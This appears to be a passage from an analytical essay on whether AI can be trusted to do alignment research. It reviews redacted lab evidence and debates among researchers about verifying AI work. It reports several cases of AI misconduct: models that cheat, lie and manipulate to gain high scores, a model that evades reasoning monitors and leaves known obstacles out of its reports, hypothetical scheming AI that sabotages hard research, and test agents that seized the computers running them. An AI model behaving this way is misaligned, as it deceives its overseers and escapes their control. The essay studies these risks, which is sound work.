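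Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so the public can't check METR's conclusions in much detail and has to rely on its judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

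Outside reviewers have corrected Anthropic's own account. METR found that the company's public risk report from August understated how much its AI development had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that someone who saw only the summary couldn't have noticed.

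A biology exercise that Anthropic ran also gives evidence about the quality of AI research. Most participants said they couldn't have finished their task within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. But the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

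### Can people delegate research they couldn't do?

In 2022 Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed building an AI that does alignment research about as well as the best people, and having people review its work. OpenAI published a similar plan, based on the idea that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, also argued that people in most fields routinely recognise good research they couldn't have done.

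Wen and colleagues, who include Leike, provide some direct support. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But they had worked on the same problem themselves, and a benchmark had already identified the methods worth reading. They also expect that if developers reward only results, AI will eventually produce ideas people can't easily verify.

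Wentworth thinks delegation usually goes badly when the buyer lacks the skill. In the discussion of his *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he says that in most successful cases the buyer could have done the work, only wanted to impress other non-experts, or bought something so standardised that other experts would catch bad work. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers. He could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he hadn't known how to pick a competent programmer.

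Jonathan Paulson replied that Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone and the head of Boeing couldn't design a modern plane. No single person fully understands such products, yet they work fairly well. Wentworth answered that a leader only needs to be able to do any given part of the work, down to the standard components. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically could and Cook can't, and that this is a major reason Apple hasn't produced another success as big as the iPhone. Even if he is right about both men, iPhones still work under Cook, so at most this shows that delegation makes products worse.

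Another commenter gave a better explanation, which is that delegation works when the buyer can check the result. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon without knowing anything about rockets, because everyone would see whether they landed. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine that way, because nobody then had a standard way to test medicines. Wentworth mostly agreed. The claim that a future model will be honest is currently more like the vaccine, because people have no reliable test for it.

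Wentworth argues that a client who can't judge an AI's alignment work also can't judge a test the AI invents for checking it. Hiring someone to verify the test doesn't help, he says, because the client then has to judge the verifier's work. He wants people to study alignment themselves, because the more they understand, the more they can safely delegate.

Chen found that agents starting from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which seems to count against Wentworth's argument. Wentworth could answer that the benchmarks had turned the job into a standardised product, and that experts had to choose those benchmarks. His objection to passing the review to another AI has some support. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in a 2024 paper, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, that language models acting as judges favour their own output.

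Christiano has become more worried. In lectures in November 2026, he warned that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A month earlier, he predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be extremely hard for people to follow and that they would have to rely on AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026).

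This is compatible with his earlier argument. People learned to recognise good research by reading authors who were mostly trying to get things right. A model optimising for a high score writes papers to satisfy the reviewer, so the same skill may work less well on them. He could still defend the general claim that recognising good research is easier than doing it, but that difference offers less protection than it seemed to in 2022.

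### Judging the work or the worker

Carlsmith explains why an author's motives matter. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow its claims, which Carlsmith calls *output-focused* evaluation. They can also look into the authors' reputations and the peer review, which he calls *process-focused* evaluation. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't have invented such a story. A superintelligent Bob could have invented it, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

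He divides research by how people evaluate its outputs:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model lies on a test |
| "Normal science" | Do experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out what inside a model causes it to lie |
| "Conceptual research" | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe |

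Carlsmith classifies research by how people can test it, however abstract it is. He counts Einstein's relativity, a great conceptual advance, as normal science because it made predictions that physicists could test. He is fairly optimistic about delegating the first two kinds, since people have a good record of evaluating them. Conceptual research worries him most, because philosophers and forecasters can disagree for a long time without anyone finding out who is right.

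He therefore suggests starting with AI that does experimental research, and using a lot of it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could train an AI without the latest results in string theory, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, reach those results with the AI's help. If debate or some other method makes this possible, it may also help people judge alignment research that is beyond them.

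When people can't judge an AI's outputs well enough, they need evidence about the process that produced them. Suppose they can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust its answers at level 3.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt this is enough. An AI's success on problems people can check shows how it will handle harder ones only if the two kinds of problem are alike in the right way, and people can't confirm that without checking the harder ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that research into making AI more capable can eventually be judged by objective measures such as revenue, while people can judge alignment only by their own fallible opinion. The commenter thinks capabilities research may be easier to automate, however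 hard people try. Carlsmith accepts that alignment is harder in some respects and that a mistake there may be impossible to undo, but he still thinks much of the research can be done through experiments.

The two 2026 experiments fit his optimism about measurable research. But both used a benchmark to decide which methods won, so they didn't test whether people can recognise good conceptual research by reading it.

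The evidence about process is much weaker if the AI is *scheming*, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. A scheming AI could do honest work at levels 1 and 2 and sabotage level 3, so people would have to rely on checking the outputs. Carlsmith says the idea of getting safety research from such a system should scare us, though in 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming.

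Newer models make this harder to judge. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes these findings. Carlsmith could fairly answer that none of this proves scheming, but a track record of good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested.

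### Plans too powerful to check

Yudkowsky went further in a 2022 essay, arguing that no plan from a superhuman AI could be both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before acting on it. The dialogue in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives one reason to believe this. Most possible plans for curing cancer wouldn't work, and most of the ones that would work involve acquiring a lot of money and power. Only a few of the many ways to do that respect everything people care about. An oracle that searches for a plan likely to work would therefore probably find a dangerous one, even if it had no wish to harm anyone.

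Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had debated Yudkowsky, replied by applying the argument to other tasks. He wrote that it clearly fails for "win a chess game against a grandmaster" and probably fails for "solve the Riemann hypothesis", a famous problem about prime numbers. He conceded that it holds for "take over the galaxy". Curing cancer and solving alignment lie in between, and the argument doesn't show whether it holds for them. Ngo hoped that the first AI able to do great science would be much worse at seizing power.

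Events seem to support him on the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported a Lean proof of it, produced with Claude. Yudkowsky could reply that a proof changes nothing in the world until someone uses it. Another participant in the discussion similarly argued that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world.

Carlsmith and OpenAI's plan both avoid part of the objection by relying on AI about as good as the best human researchers, instead of asking for a superhuman plan. People have a better chance of following such an AI's work, and it could then help with the next system. Yudkowsky's side would answer that an AI this good at research may already be good at deceiving people and gaining power.

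An incident Christiano discussed in his lectures makes that answer harder to dismiss. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the group of computers running the test. Christiano thinks they followed almost the same steps as an attempted takeover would, except that they didn't treat people as obstacles or try to seize control of everything. If he is right, Ngo can't count on research systems being bad at gaining power. Ngo could still point out that these agents lacked the ambition to take over, but saying that future agents will lack it too is a prediction, like the company's fifth claim.
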